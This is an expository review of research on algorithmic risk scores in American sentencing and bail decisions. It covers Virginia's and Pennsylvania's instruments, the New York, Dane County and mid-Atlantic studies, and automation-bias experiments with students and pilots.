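| Simulated rule | Change in incarceration | Extra change for under-23s |
|---|---|---|
| No low-risk offender is incarcerated | 19 points lower | 12 points higher |
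| Low-risk offenders get 12 months in jail instead of prison, or no incarceration instead of jail | 7 points lower | 8 points higher |
| As in the row above, and each higher-risk offender gets the average sentence for similar cases | 5 points higher | 11 points higher |
| No low-risk offender is incarcerated, and each higher-risk offender gets the average sentence for similar cases | 7 points lower | 16 points higher |
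| What judges actually did | 1 point higher (not clearly different from zero) | about 4 points higher |

The method probably explains the third version's rise in incarceration. If judges gave nine of ten similar offenders a year in prison and the tenth probation, the average sentence would be almost 11 months. Giving everyone that average would send the tenth offender to prison too.

In every version, strict adherence to the risk score would have hurt young offenders relative to older ones, and by more than the judges' actual decisions did. The effect by race is less clear. In the version where no low-risk offender was incarcerated, sentences for Black offenders would have become about 18 percent longer relative to those for other offenders, but the other three versions showed no clear change.

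These simulations cover only sentences and don't predict how many crimes the additional people released would commit. Predicting that would require another assumption, usually that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same scores. Suppose 100 offenders have the same score, judges release 40 of them, and ten of the 40 reoffend. On this assumption, 15 of the 60 imprisoned offenders would also have reoffended if released. But if judges had imprisoned those who seemed most dangerous in court, and were good at recognizing them, the true number might be 25 of the 60. If judges had decided by blame alone, 15 might be about right.

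A strict rule could also change how prosecutors behave. The instrument doesn't apply to offenses with a mandatory prison term, so a prosecutor who thought a low-risk defendant deserved prison might insist on a plea to one of those offenses. The simulation doesn't account for this because it keeps the charges as they were.

### How much Virginia judges differ

In the 2016 fiscal year, 42 percent of the 3,396 eligible offenders statewide who scored as low-risk received an alternative sentence, compared with 23 percent of those who scored above the cutoff. The rate for low-risk offenders varied widely between judges, from 7 percent for one judge to 85 percent for another. Some of the most extreme rates may come from judges who saw few such cases, but the rate also ranged from 22 to 67 percent across whole judicial circuits.

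Between November 2017 and January 2018, 85 of Virginia's 161 circuit judges answered a survey about the instrument. About eight in ten thought sentences for drug and property offenders should reflect the risk of reoffending. Only about half always or almost always considered the instrument's result, and about a third relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared using the worksheets to visiting a psychic. Virginia had given its judges almost no training on the subject.

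Many judges also had few good options for a low-risk offender. Seven in ten called local alternatives, such as outpatient drug treatment, less than adequate, and another 5 percent said they were virtually nonexistent. One judge reported that offenders in the area waited 13 weeks for a first appointment with mental health services. Three-quarters said more programs would change how they sentenced. Sentencing records also show that judges imposed more alternatives without jail in places with more treatment available. Those places may differ in other ways, such as having more money or more lenient voters, so the correlation doesn't show how much a new clinic would change sentencing.

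A judge who jails a low-risk drug user may therefore agree that he is low-risk and think he deserves leniency, but doubt that probation without treatment will work. The worksheet identifies people who could safely avoid prison, but it doesn't provide them with a place in a treatment program.

### What Pennsylvania's instrument tells a judge

Pennsylvania's legislature required a risk assessment instrument for sentencing in 2010, and the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument took effect in July 2020. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), it adds up points for age, gender, earlier convictions, the current offense and any juvenile record, for a total between 0 and 18. An offender under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The instrument uses the total to class the offender as low, typical or high risk.

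The judge never sees the total or the category. A small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the offender is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge find out more, usually by ordering a pre-sentence report, before deciding whether the offender is a good candidate for an alternative sentence.

The score can therefore affect a sentence only if the judge notices the label, orders a report she wouldn't otherwise have ordered, and changes the sentence because of what she learns from it. Suppose judges notice the label in half of the labeled cases, order an extra report in a fifth of those, and change the sentence after a tenth of the extra reports. The label would then change the sentence in only one labeled case in 100.

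The label also doesn't distinguish between low and high risk, so a judge who reads it as a warning could be sentencing one of the lowest-risk offenders in the county. Virginia's instrument is much more direct, because a checked box is a recommendation for a particular kind of sentence.

### Why the judges ignored it

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, including those that contain Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. She also spoke to three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. She developed the questions with help from two consultants, one of whom had been in prison, from a group that campaigns against life imprisonment.

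Almost none of the judges used the instrument. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". One judge didn't believe the county had such an instrument and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

Pruss looks for the main explanation in how the courts and the commission were organized, rather than in algorithm aversion, because the judges' views of risk assessment were mixed. About half worried that the instrument ignored a defendant's humanity, and one told Pruss they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But a small majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case, and many wanted more data when sentencing. One enthusiast preferred the more detailed instrument that the local probation department already used.

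Part of the explanation is that judges already had settled habits about ordering pre-sentence reports. Depending on the judge and the county, they ordered one after every trial, only in serious cases or almost never. Nearly half said the reports weren't helpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. The instrument was meant to change when judges ordered reports, but none of them wanted to change that.

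The commission had also removed much of what a judge might have found useful. An earlier version of the instrument displayed the risk score and how it compared with other offenders' scores. The commission received more than 100 public comments between 2017 and 2019, nearly all negative, and many commenters warned that the instrument would reinforce racial bias. It responded by hiding the scores and by predicting new convictions instead of new arrests, which critics linked to racial profiling. These changes reduced the harm the instrument could do but left judges with a label that contained very little information. Several judges said they would rather see the category or the calculation.

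Finally, many judges didn't know what the label was. The commission had planned six months of training starting in January 2020, but staff said the pandemic disrupted it. Some judges asked Pruss to show them where the label appeared on the form. Others thought they had to request the assessment, although the system generates it automatically. Ordinary judicial training may not have helped much either, since one judge had an online training session running in the background while talking to Pruss.

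Following the recommendation could also have harmed the people it was meant to help. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days or more, so a low-risk defendant who would otherwise have gone home after a short sentence might spend that time in jail waiting for it. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks on the basis of a computer program. Probation officers feared a flood of requests for reports and had received no extra money to write them.

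### What the interviews can't establish

Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17 percent agreed to take part. Some participants introduced her to others. She thinks the participants probably knew more about risk instruments than most judges do, which would make their lack of interest more telling. This is plausible, since some judges declined because they didn't know enough about the instrument. But judges who disliked the instrument may also have been more eager to talk.

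Nobody can verify a judge's claim that the label made no difference, as with the sentencing judge's statement in *Loomis*, but the commission's data offer a partial check. How often judges ordered reports did not change in the expected way after the instrument was introduced. However, the launch coincided with the first months of the pandemic, which disrupted courts in many ways, so a simple before-and-after comparison could miss a small effect.

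The interviews are better evidence of which reasons judges had than of how much each reason mattered. If the commission had trained every judge, some might have started using the label, or they might have fully understood it and still found it useless. Only a trial that trained some judges and not others could distinguish these possibilities. Pruss also argues that such instruments use scarce resources without proven benefits, and she discloses that she has campaigned against similar technology. Her evidence supports this conclusion for Pennsylvania's instrument in its first years, but a clearer instrument with a direct recommendation might have had different results.

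### When disregarding a score is legitimate

Judges' discretion kept the policy from achieving its goal in both states. Virginia judges used the score to decide who went to prison, but they did not reduce the number who did. Pennsylvania judges apparently ignored the score and sentenced as before. Asking judges is a fairly easy way to discover that they ignore a score, but selective use is harder to detect because each decision may look reasonable and the pattern appears only across thousands of cases.

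Leniency toward young offenders is the best case for selective use. Virginia's legislature left the final decision to judges, and immaturity is a long-accepted reason for less punishment. A judge who disregards the points a risk score adds for youth may be acting on that reason. She should still treat young offenders alike, because immaturity would not justify leniency only toward those who remind her of her own children.

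The racial gap is different because no accepted purpose of punishment makes a Black offender more blameworthy than a white one who committed the same crime. If judges were more willing to follow a recommendation for leniency when the offender was white, they were misusing their discretion, even if no single sentence would prove it.

Treating Virginia's blank box as a reason for prison is also hard to defend. The commission designed the instrument to find people who could avoid prison, which is similar to the use of low scores that the Wisconsin court approved in *Loomis*. A judge may have other good reasons to imprison an offender who scores above the cutoff, but someone who would otherwise get probation shouldn't go to prison because the instrument didn't recommend leniency.

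Whether a judge can legitimately decline to use the instrument depends on what she knows. A Pennsylvania judge exercises judgment when she has spoken to the defendant, understands the label and decides that a report would only keep him in jail longer. If she goes without a report because she never noticed the label, she hasn't exercised judgment, and the fault is mostly with the people who introduced the instrument without making sure that judges understood it.

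A legislature's policy can also fail when each judge has a defensible reason for departing from it. Suppose Virginia's instrument recommends alternative sentences for 25 of every 100 offenders and judges accept 11 of them. They might refuse the other 14 because five offenders planned their crimes carefully, six need drug treatment that isn't available locally, and three appear before judges who distrust worksheets. More treatment places could change the outcome for the six, and better training might help with the three, but the legislature would have to change its view of punishment to divert the five. Virginia can't count these groups because judges don't have to explain their refusals. In the survey, six in ten judges thought that requiring written reasons would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed the requirement, some because of the time it would take.

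## Do risk scores make judges' decisions more accurate?

In the first randomized trial of a risk score in a working court, judges made about as many errors with the score as without it. Studies of two large American cities suggest that an algorithm could still predict better than most judges, including judges who receive its advice and override it. All the evidence is about decisions to release people before trial, where accuracy is easier to define than at sentencing.

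### Why researchers study bail

Shortly after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge isn't supposed to consider guilt or the punishment the crime deserves. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the task in New York City as predicting whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. The court usually learns within months whether a released defendant appeared, and it records this itself, so the data depend less on policing than arrest records do.

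Court records show whether a defendant came back to court only if the judge released him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes, or "labels", anyone can observe. They can check what happened when an algorithm would have jailed someone the judge released, but not what would have happened if the judge had followed an algorithm's recommendation to release someone he jailed.

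Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants who were released, as discussed earlier for Virginia, can be unfair to judges. A judge might release one of two 25-year-olds with identical records but jail the other because his sister told the court he had bought a plane ticket. If researchers assume the jailed man was no riskier than the released one, they will count a good decision as a mistake.

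Researchers can also mistake a difference in aims for a bad prediction, an error known as the omitted payoff problem. A judge might release a mother who has a 40 percent risk of missing court because jailing her would send her children into foster care. The judge may have predicted the risk correctly and accepted it. Bail law leaves less room for such aims than sentencing law does, but judges can still have them.

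### New York's judges and an algorithm

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used data on 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and came before New York City judges for a release decision. They trained an algorithm on some of these cases and tested it on others. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs included age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

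New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so "crime" in the study's main results means failure to appear in court, even if the defendant missed the hearing because they overslept.

Judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear in court. They also released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. This doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because they may have recognized it and still thought jail too harsh.

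Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones to separate these explanations. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges at the same courthouse get similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If these slightly stricter judges had jailed people in order of predicted risk, all their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent, but only about a third did.

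The extra detentions reduced failures to appear by 9.9 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues then calculated the effect of jailing the riskiest defendants among those the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. Jailing the same number of extra people, starting with the riskiest, would have reduced failures to appear by 20.1 percent. Raising the detention rate by only 2.8 percentage points would have matched the judges' 9.9 percent reduction.

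Because this calculation only adds detentions, it doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done if released. But it assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at telling which defendants with the same predicted risk will return to court.

### The simulated gains

If the algorithm decided every case, it would also release some people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records to estimate how these people would have behaved. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the version published in 2018 reports up to 24.7 percent less crime with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9 percent fewer people in jail with the same amount of crime.

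For every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed about 264 and released 736, of whom about 112 failed to appear. By following the algorithm, the judges could have jailed the same number and reduced failures to appear to about 84, or jailed only about 153 with failures to appear still at about 112. They could not have achieved both reductions in full.

The true gains would be smaller if judges had often jailed people because of warning signs missing from the records, but Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see.

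The researchers also checked whether the algorithm did better on failures to appear only by doing worse on something else judges care about. It reduced violent crime as well, and they could design the release rule to reduce crime, jailing and racial disparities together. These results make it less likely that judges' other aims explain the algorithm's apparent advantage, though the checks cover only the aims the researchers could measure.

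New York's judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, covering items such as whether the defendant had a phone and whether anyone would come to court in support. The study therefore compares a sophisticated algorithm with judges who had a simple one. In a second dataset of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, the simulated gains were smaller, at 18.8 percent less crime or 24.5 percent fewer people in jail. Crime in this dataset included new arrests as well as failures to appear.

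Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a reanalysis of the New York data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm in cases where judges made these mistakes improved the results. But whether an algorithm should replace judges in every case depended on how one weighs needless detention against misconduct.

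### Why the judges did worse

This is partly because judges gave too much weight to the current charge. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the New York judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. A man arrested for a small theft who has missed five earlier court dates may be much more likely to miss the next one than a first offender charged with assault.

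Judges were also inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them. The simulated decisions had better results than the judges' actual decisions.

The imitation of the judges uses only the records, which leave out things like a defendant's manner. If judges had departed from their usual pattern mainly because they noticed something useful, the imitation should have done worse than they did. It didn't, so they seem instead to have reacted to things that don't predict behavior, such as their own mood or a defendant's appearance.

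### A trial in Dane County

Kleinberg and colleagues didn't propose letting an algorithm decide, and their simulation can't show how judges would use the algorithm's predictions as advice. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how judges use advice from the points-based Public Safety Assessment (PSA). At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released. A fixed formula turns the PSA's three scores into a recommendation for one or the other.

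*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an experiment covering 1,891 first arrests. The researchers calculated an algorithm's recommendation in every case but chose at random whether the judge would see it. The judge still decided every case, so the experiment didn't leave anyone's freedom to an algorithm or to chance.

This design avoids the selective labels problem. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The table shows invented results for 1,000 cases in each group.

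| Result | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no trouble | 600 | 595 |
| Signature bond, then trouble | 150 | 145 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. Let H be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Judges gave a signature bond to 600 of them when the score was hidden and 595 when it was shown, so the number given cash bail needlessly is H − 600 with the score hidden and H − 595 with it shown. Whatever H is, showing the score leads to five more needless cash bail decisions. It also prevents five bad releases, so the total number of errors stays the same.

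The method works only if the score affects defendants through the judge's decision alone. It would fail if hearing from the judge that they were high-risk made defendants more careful about court dates.

### What the judge did with the score

The next table shows how often the judge's real decisions matched the recommendation, calculated from the counts in the study.

| Judge's decision | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
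|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| More lenient than recommended | 21% | 17% |
| Harsher than recommended | 9% | 7% |

The judge agreed with the PSA about 70 percent of the time without seeing its recommendation, and showing it raised agreement by about six percentage points. Most of the agreement in cases where the judge saw the recommendation would therefore probably have occurred anyway. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25 percent of cases in both groups, so showing the recommendation barely changed its overall use.

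Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the risk score did not significantly change the judge's error rate, whether they counted failures to appear, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found no significant change for men or women, or for white or non-white defendants. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

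The 1,891 cases are about 40 percent of those in the trial. In a 2024 version of the study, Ben-Michael and colleagues called the results an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. They also measured bail decisions, not time in jail. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration authorities want them held.

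### The PSA without a judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had decided every case. Nobody in the trial received a decision this way, but when the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the outcome shows whether bail was needed. The uncertain cases are those in which the judge imposed cash bail although the PSA recommended release. There were only 159 of these, so the researchers could allow for every possible outcome in them and still get a fairly narrow range of estimates.

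Following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have led to cash bail in about 36 percent of cases. It would have resulted in more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, without clearly preventing more bad releases. For new violent crime, the judge's decisions were preferable even if a needless cash bail decision is only about a third as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For failures to appear, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable only if needless bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed court date.

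Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. But this is weak evidence about newer AI systems, because the test used only one model and one prompt covering a dozen facts.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on hundreds of thousands of local cases and compared it with judges who released the same number of people. In Dane County, the PSA was harsher than the judge, and a harsher rule produces more needless bail even if it ranks defendants equally well. The PSA might have done better against the judge with a higher cutoff.

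### Which overrides improve on the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk score. The judges see a recommendation to release or detain but make the final decision.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 miss court or commit a new crime. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her choices led to two extra cases of misconduct. This method doesn't penalize a judge for wanting to release more people, because the algorithm's release rate is set to match hers.

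This comparison requires an estimate of how often jailed low-scoring defendants would have misbehaved if released. Angelova and colleagues made this estimate by comparing judges, who receive similar cases but release different shares of defendants. If 10 percent of low-scoring defendants misbehave when a judge releases 80 percent of them, and 11 percent do when another judge releases 90 percent, the trend suggests about 12 percent if a judge released them all. Other ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

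On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10 percent did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a total of 62 judges, so only about six beat the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar demographics, political affiliations and experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm lacks.

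In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to aggravating circumstances.

A judge who sets bail at $1,000 for a low-risk defendant may expect him to pay and go home, but if he has only $50, he stays in jail. Knowing about the defendant's finances can prevent this mistake. The worse judges set money bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to require counseling or addiction treatment.

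The worse judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They became much more likely to detain other defendants, even those with low risk scores, but this did not detectably reduce misconduct.

Angelova and colleagues say their evidence on the reasons for these differences is suggestive. The better judges may also seem more skilled at prediction partly because they choose better conditions of release. If a judge sends a defendant to drug treatment and he then comes to court, she may have lowered his risk rather than predicted it correctly.

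The study also compares judges who had the score with the algorithm acting alone, so it can't show how they would have decided without any score. A judge who overrides the score poorly might still decide more accurately with it than without it, if she follows it in enough other cases.

### Lenient recommendations and race

A recommendation can influence judges even if it doesn't improve their predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright's results are consistent with the recommendation changing what a judge risks by making a decision, much as a low score may protect Virginia's judges from criticism.

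Judges may not extend that protection equally to all defendants. In an earlier study of bail in Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all receive a recommendation of release without money bail, and judges reject it for 30 of the Black defendants but only 20 of the white ones. Ten more Black defendants than white defendants would then be denied release without money bail, even though both groups received the same recommendation.

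The difference in override rates doesn't by itself show that the overrides were inaccurate, because judges might have known something about the Black defendants that made them higher-risk than their scores indicated. But the results from the mid-Atlantic city give reason to doubt this. Most judges there used extra information badly, and the worst of them gave more weight to race, so overrides can make decisions both less accurate and less equal.

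### What applies to sentencing

The simulated gains in New York do not carry over to sentencing. Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be "foolish" to conclude from predictions of reoffending that an algorithm could improve sentences, because judges must also consider matters such as retribution, deterrence and remorse. Virginia's judges, for example, don't necessarily underestimate the risk that young offenders will reoffend when they sentence them leniently.

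Predicting what a defendant will do is also less useful at sentencing than at bail. Jail almost guarantees that a defendant will be available for trial, so a bail judge mainly needs to know how likely he is to flee if released. A prison term prevents most crimes outside prison while it lasts, but it can also make a person more or less likely to offend afterward. A judge choosing between one year and three would need to know how each sentence would change the offender's later behavior, which an ordinary risk score doesn't measure.

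The scores may also be less accurate. The New York algorithm had an AUC of 0.71 for failure to appear, well above the Virginia score's 0.58 for new convictions. The two figures concern different outcomes and populations, but a score as weak as Virginia's is unlikely to produce gains like those simulated in New York.

The evidence about judges' inconsistency is more relevant. A sentencing judge who estimates the risk of reoffending interprets much of the same information as a bail judge, and may also give too much weight to a frightening charge or a recent case. This is a reason to suspect similar mistakes in these estimates, but it doesn't show how common they are. The proportion of judges who beat the algorithm could be quite different when the prediction covers several years.

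The Dane County result is consistent with Virginia's, where using a risk score at sentencing did not detectably reduce reoffending. However, a result from one county and one instrument doesn't rule out that a more accurate score, or one that judges trusted more, would help.

Researchers could run a similar trial at sentencing by randomly choosing which judges' files include a score. The trial could show whether the score changed who went to prison and whether fewer of the people on probation reoffended. But researchers could not count every prison sentence for someone who would not have reoffended as an error, because some of those people might deserve prison for what they had done.

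## Is automation bias the main problem?

Automation bias is easy to produce in a laboratory, but it doesn't appear to be the main problem in the American courts that researchers have studied. Judges there often depart from risk scores, and in at least one large city most judges' departures made decisions worse. But none of the court studies described so far directly tested whether judges overlook a score's mistakes that the case file would reveal, so automation bias could still cause serious errors in a minority of cases.

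### Errors in the cockpit

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output although other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a judge might imprison an offender because the worksheet counts a conviction that the court record in the same file attributes to the offender's brother. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a bank analyst might overlook an applicant's dismissal letter because her screen showed no warning.

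In the classic experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarizes their paper. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students used a basic flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch a map and four gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right.

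Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
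| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. Yet the aid improved their overall results. It gained them about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and cost them about six on the other 12. This works out at a gain of 0.13 for each event the aid got right and a loss of 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If w is the share of events it gets wrong, the gains and losses cancel when

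0.13 × (1 − w) = 0.52 × w

which gives w = 0.2. If the students had kept behaving in the same way, the aid would have made them worse overall once it was wrong about more than one event in five.

Pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

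These experiments are a clear test because the gauges always showed the right answer. A judge has no gauge that shows whether a defendant will reoffend. If she releases a low-scoring defendant who then commits a robbery, the score was misleading, but she showed automation bias only if she failed to use evidence she had against it. The closest equivalents to a faulty cockpit warning are factual mistakes, such as a conviction recorded incorrectly on a worksheet or last year's income in a credit model.

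### Why people stop checking

People have limited attention, and when an aid is usually right, they have a reason to direct it elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. A bank analyst who answers customers' calls while working through a queue of applications faces similar competing demands.

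The students in the simulator also had a competing task, because they had to track a target that never stopped moving. Those who had the aid checked the gauges less, but it didn't improve their tracking, and they found the work just as hard as the students without it did.

A lighter workload would not prevent every error. Someone can fail to look at contrary evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in and decide that the computer must be right. An analyst with ten more minutes might open a bank statement she would otherwise have skipped, but she might still dismiss what it showed if she assumed the model had already accounted for it.

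People may also check less because they feel less responsible. In Skitka's report, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered the questions about responsibility afterward, so some may have been describing how much they had relied on the aid.

If shared responsibility weakens people's effort, adding a second person may not help. Skitka tested this with another 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen significantly reduced errors. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 out of six with the ordinary training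 to 2.6, but had no effect on omission errors.

Making someone answerable for a decision may not change how carefully they check it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some pilots accountable in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking.

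Some of these pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. A judge who sincerely says she checked a score against the file could be making the same mistake, so interviews are a poor way to measure how common automation bias is.

### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate alone can't measure automation bias because it doesn't show which outputs people override. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. If people override 100 of them, the number of correct decisions could rise to 1,000 or fall to 800, depending on which ones they override.

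| Reviewer | Overrides | System errors corrected | New errors made | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| Overrides selectively | 100 | 60 | 40 | 920 |

The last two reviewers both override 10 percent of the decisions, but the random reviewer makes the results worse and the selective reviewer improves them. The difference appears only in separate override rates for the system's right and wrong decisions. The random reviewer overrides 10 percent of each, while the selective reviewer overrides 60 percent of the wrong decisions and about 4 percent of the right ones.

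Even these separate rates don't measure automation bias. The selective reviewer left 40 of the system's errors in place, but in 30 of those cases the file might have contained nothing to suggest an error. In the other ten, she might have made some of the same mistakes without the system. If she would have gotten four of the ten wrong on her own, the system's influence accounts for the other six.

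To measure automation bias, a researcher therefore needs to know which outputs were wrong, which of those errors the person could have detected, and what similar people do without the output. Skitka and her colleagues had all this information. Researchers who study real courts and banks rarely have it, partly because of the selective labels problem.

### People who had the same facts as the score

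The cockpit experiments gave people better evidence than the aid used. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested people who had almost the same evidence as a risk score. Green and Chen recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial if released. The courts had released all these defendants, so Green and Chen knew the actual outcomes.

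The profiles listed the defendant's race and gender, along with the five facts used to calculate the score: age, type of offense, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and missed court dates. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw the score's prediction. The score had an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of instruments courts use.

Participants earned up to eight cents for each estimate, in proportion to

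1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. This formula rewards honesty. Someone who believes a defendant's risk is 30 percent can expect a reward of 0.79 on average by saying so, but only 0.70 by saying zero.

Participants who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score did. They had almost no information that the score didn't already reflect, so on average they would have done better to copy it. They relied on the score too little, which is close to the opposite of automation bias.

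Accounts of this experiment can seem to disagree about whether the score helped because they make different comparisons. Green and Chen emphasize that participants who saw the score did worse than the score alone, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these participants did better than those who didn't see it. Both would be true if, for example, the average reward was 0.75 without the score, 0.77 with it and 0.80 for the score alone.

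The more confident participants were, the worse they tended to perform, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were also unrelated to its actual accuracy. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen then tested several ways of presenting a score, for loan applications as well as pretrial release. Almost every version made predictions more accurate, but none led participants to rely on the score more when it performed better. If this is also true of loan officers, an average improvement could hide many cases in which an officer trusts a bad score or rejects a good one.

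The *Disparate Interactions* experiment also found that people responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured its influence on estimates as

(average with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it)

If people estimate a defendant's risk at 40 percent without the score, and those who see a score of 60 percent estimate it at 50 percent, the estimate has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the score, an influence of 0.5. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without it, its influence was about 26 percent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. In this example, a score that raised the estimate by 10 points for white defendants would raise it by about 12.6 points for Black defendants, an influence of about 0.63.

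Participants were also 36 percent more likely to depart from the score toward higher risk when the defendant was Black. They therefore treated Black defendants more harshly both by following harsh scores more readily and by overriding scores upward more often. A single measure of how much people trust the score would miss this pattern.

The participants were members of the public rather than judges, and they decided from short profiles with only a few cents at stake. The experiment shows that people who are given a score and allowed to override it don't necessarily know when they should, but it can't show how often judges make the same mistakes.

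### Intervening in the wrong cases

Human monitors can intervene often and still miss the worst mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova which found that monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

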